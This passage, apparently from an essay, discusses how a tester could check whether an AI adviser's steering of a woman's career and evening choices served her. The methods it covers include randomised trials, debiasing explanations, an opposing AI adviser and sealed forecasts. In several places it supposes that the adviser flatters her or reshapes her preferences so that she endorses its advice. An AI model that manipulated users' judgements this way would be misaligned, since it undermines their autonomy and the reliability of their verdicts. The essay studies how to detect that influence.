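Some outcomes don't depend on what the woman believes. If the adviser told her that her old department would close, she can find out whether it did, even though she no longer works there. This is one of the few ways to check a forecast about the option she rejected. Her pay and contracted hours are also hard for an adviser to influence once she has signed. A promotion is easier to influence, because a confident forecast may have made her work harder for it.

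Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satellite navigation device, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. If the woman wrote down what she wanted from a job before she asked for advice, the tester can check whether she got it. If she did, that would suggest the adviser knew how to help her get it. But the adviser might have known a lot about employers and very little about her, and she could get everything she wrote down and still be unhappy.

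### People who knew her before

Old friends may remember what she used to want and notice that she now sleeps badly or has stopped complaining about work. They are most useful if they never used the adviser. But they can't supply the missing verdict either, and much of what they know about the new job comes from her. If she tells them she had outgrown her old job, they may repeat the adviser's explanation without knowing where it came from.

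A forecast that a friend recorded before the move would be more useful than the friend's memory. If friends predicted people's verdicts as well as the adviser did, the adviser might still know people better than they know themselves, but no better than their friends do.

### Explaining the influence and asking again

The tester could tell her how the adviser may have swayed her and then repeat the question. But beliefs can survive the discovery that they had no basis. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. The researchers then revealed that the scores were invented. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. Observers who had watched the scoring and the explanation made the same mistake, which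 is another reason for caution about friends' reports.

A fuller explanation, which also described how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them, removed most of the error in people's views of themselves. The tester should therefore tell the woman that the adviser flattered her, and also explain how a compliment can change the way someone remembers a decision and why the change may remain after she has discounted the compliment.

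To measure the effect of this explanation, the tester can give it to a random half of users before the final question and to the other half afterwards. If 80% endorse their move without the explanation and 70% with it, some of the endorsement probably depended on users not noticing the influence. Alternatively, the explanation may have put people off a job that suited them, or they may have given the answer they thought the tester wanted. If both halves endorsed their move at the same rate, the result would be even harder to interpret, because the endorsement might be well founded or the influence might have survived the explanation.

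After the explanation, the tester can also ask whether she is glad that the adviser pushed her. Pettigrew treats this as a separate question from whether she is glad about the choice.

### A second adviser on the other side

The tester can also have another AI argue that she should have stayed. Suppose a random third of users hear an AI criticize their move, another third hear one support it, and the rest hear neither. If 60% endorse the move after hearing the criticism, 85% after hearing the support, and 80% after hearing neither, then one conversation can change many people's verdicts, so the 80% is weak evidence of what the first adviser knew.

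If the opposing adviser changes nobody's mind, people may have good reasons for their verdicts, or they may have become attached to a choice they can't take back. If it does change their minds, it may just have been more persuasive than the first adviser. The two advisers should at least run on different models and work from the same facts. It would be cruel to try this on someone who is happy with a decision she can't reverse, so it is better to introduce the opposing adviser before she decides.

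### Many small decisions by one person

A tester could randomise advice about a woman's evenings, which recur, but not about her career as a whole, which happens only once. The adviser would suggest how to spend the evening on randomly chosen days and make no suggestion on the others. Each morning, she would record whether the previous evening was right for her.

If she endorses 80% of advised evenings and 60% of the others, the tester would need about 80 of each, or a little over five months, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% would take about 580 evenings in total. On days without advice, she and the adviser can both record sealed forecasts of how she will judge what she has planned. If the adviser's forecasts are consistently better, that shows it can predict this particular woman's judgments better than she can, which a trial with thousands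 of people can't show.

These sums assume that advice on one evening doesn't affect the next. Drug trials that switch a patient between treatments often include a pause so that the first drug can wear off. But if the adviser persuades her in March that she loves live music, she may still love it in May. Suppose her endorsement of unadvised evenings rises from 60% to 75% as her tastes come to match the suggestions, while her endorsement of advised evenings stays at 80%. The difference falls from 20 points to 5, so the adviser seems to have less influence even though its influence has spread to her unadvised evenings.

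Waiting for the effect of the advice to wear off would remove the change in preferences that the tester wants to measure. A better test starts with several weeks of no advice, then randomly assigns each later week a lot of advice or a little. If she judges unadvised evenings differently after weeks with a lot of advice, the advice is still affecting her judgment. A lasting change would make this comparison less clear, because it would affect every later week. The tester could still compare her later judgments with those from the opening weeks, but the season, her health or her friends may have changed since then.

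A good record of advice about evenings out might not extend to advice about careers, because a new job often creates the attachments that worry Harman and an evening out rarely does.

### What a group can show about one woman

Suppose a trial finds that 80% of advised people endorse what they did, compared with 60% of people who got no advice. Then at least 20 of every 100 advised people endorsed their choice only because of the advice. At most 40 did, because the other 60 would have endorsed their choice without advice. So between a quarter and a half of the 80 endorsements are due to the advice.

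If the woman is typical of those who said yes, that range is the best estimate of the chance that her yes depended on the advice. A bigger trial would make the 80% and the 60% more precise, but it wouldn't close the gap between a quarter and a half, because nobody can be in both arms. The range covers both people whom the advice led to a better option and people whose judgement it changed.

Equal endorsement rates wouldn't prove that advice had no effect on anyone. If 70% endorsed their choice in both arms, the advice might have led up to 30 people in every hundred to endorse their choice and stopped just as many others from endorsing theirs.

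Harman thinks later gladness is usually a sign that a choice was right, unless something undermines it, such as misleading evidence, attachment to a person, or an inability to identify with who one would otherwise have become. A tester can therefore ask the woman why she is glad. "I'm home in time for dinner" is better evidence that she chose well than "I can't imagine being the person who stayed", particularly if she wanted to be home for dinner before she used the adviser.

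### Choices she can reverse

The tester can learn more if the woman's old firm would take her back, or if she can try the new one on a secondment. Harman considers the principle that people should do something if they would be glad to have done it and would regret not having done it. None of her examples of people who would be glad either way counts against this principle, though she leaves open whether other examples might. Once the woman has tried both jobs, she can at least say whether she would regret going back.

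She would still be judging the old job after hearing the advice and working elsewhere. If the tester can randomise which job people try first, comparing the two orders would show how much the order matters. Staying in the new job when she is free to leave is weaker evidence than it seems. Sunstein imagines a woman, Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health insurance plan and is content to stay in it, but who would also have been content to stay in an expensive plan if she had been enrolled in that instead.

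She gets no such second look after having a child, emigrating or undergoing major surgery. For decisions like these, she should write down what she wants and how she expects to feel before she consults the adviser, because she can't reliably reconstruct either afterwards.
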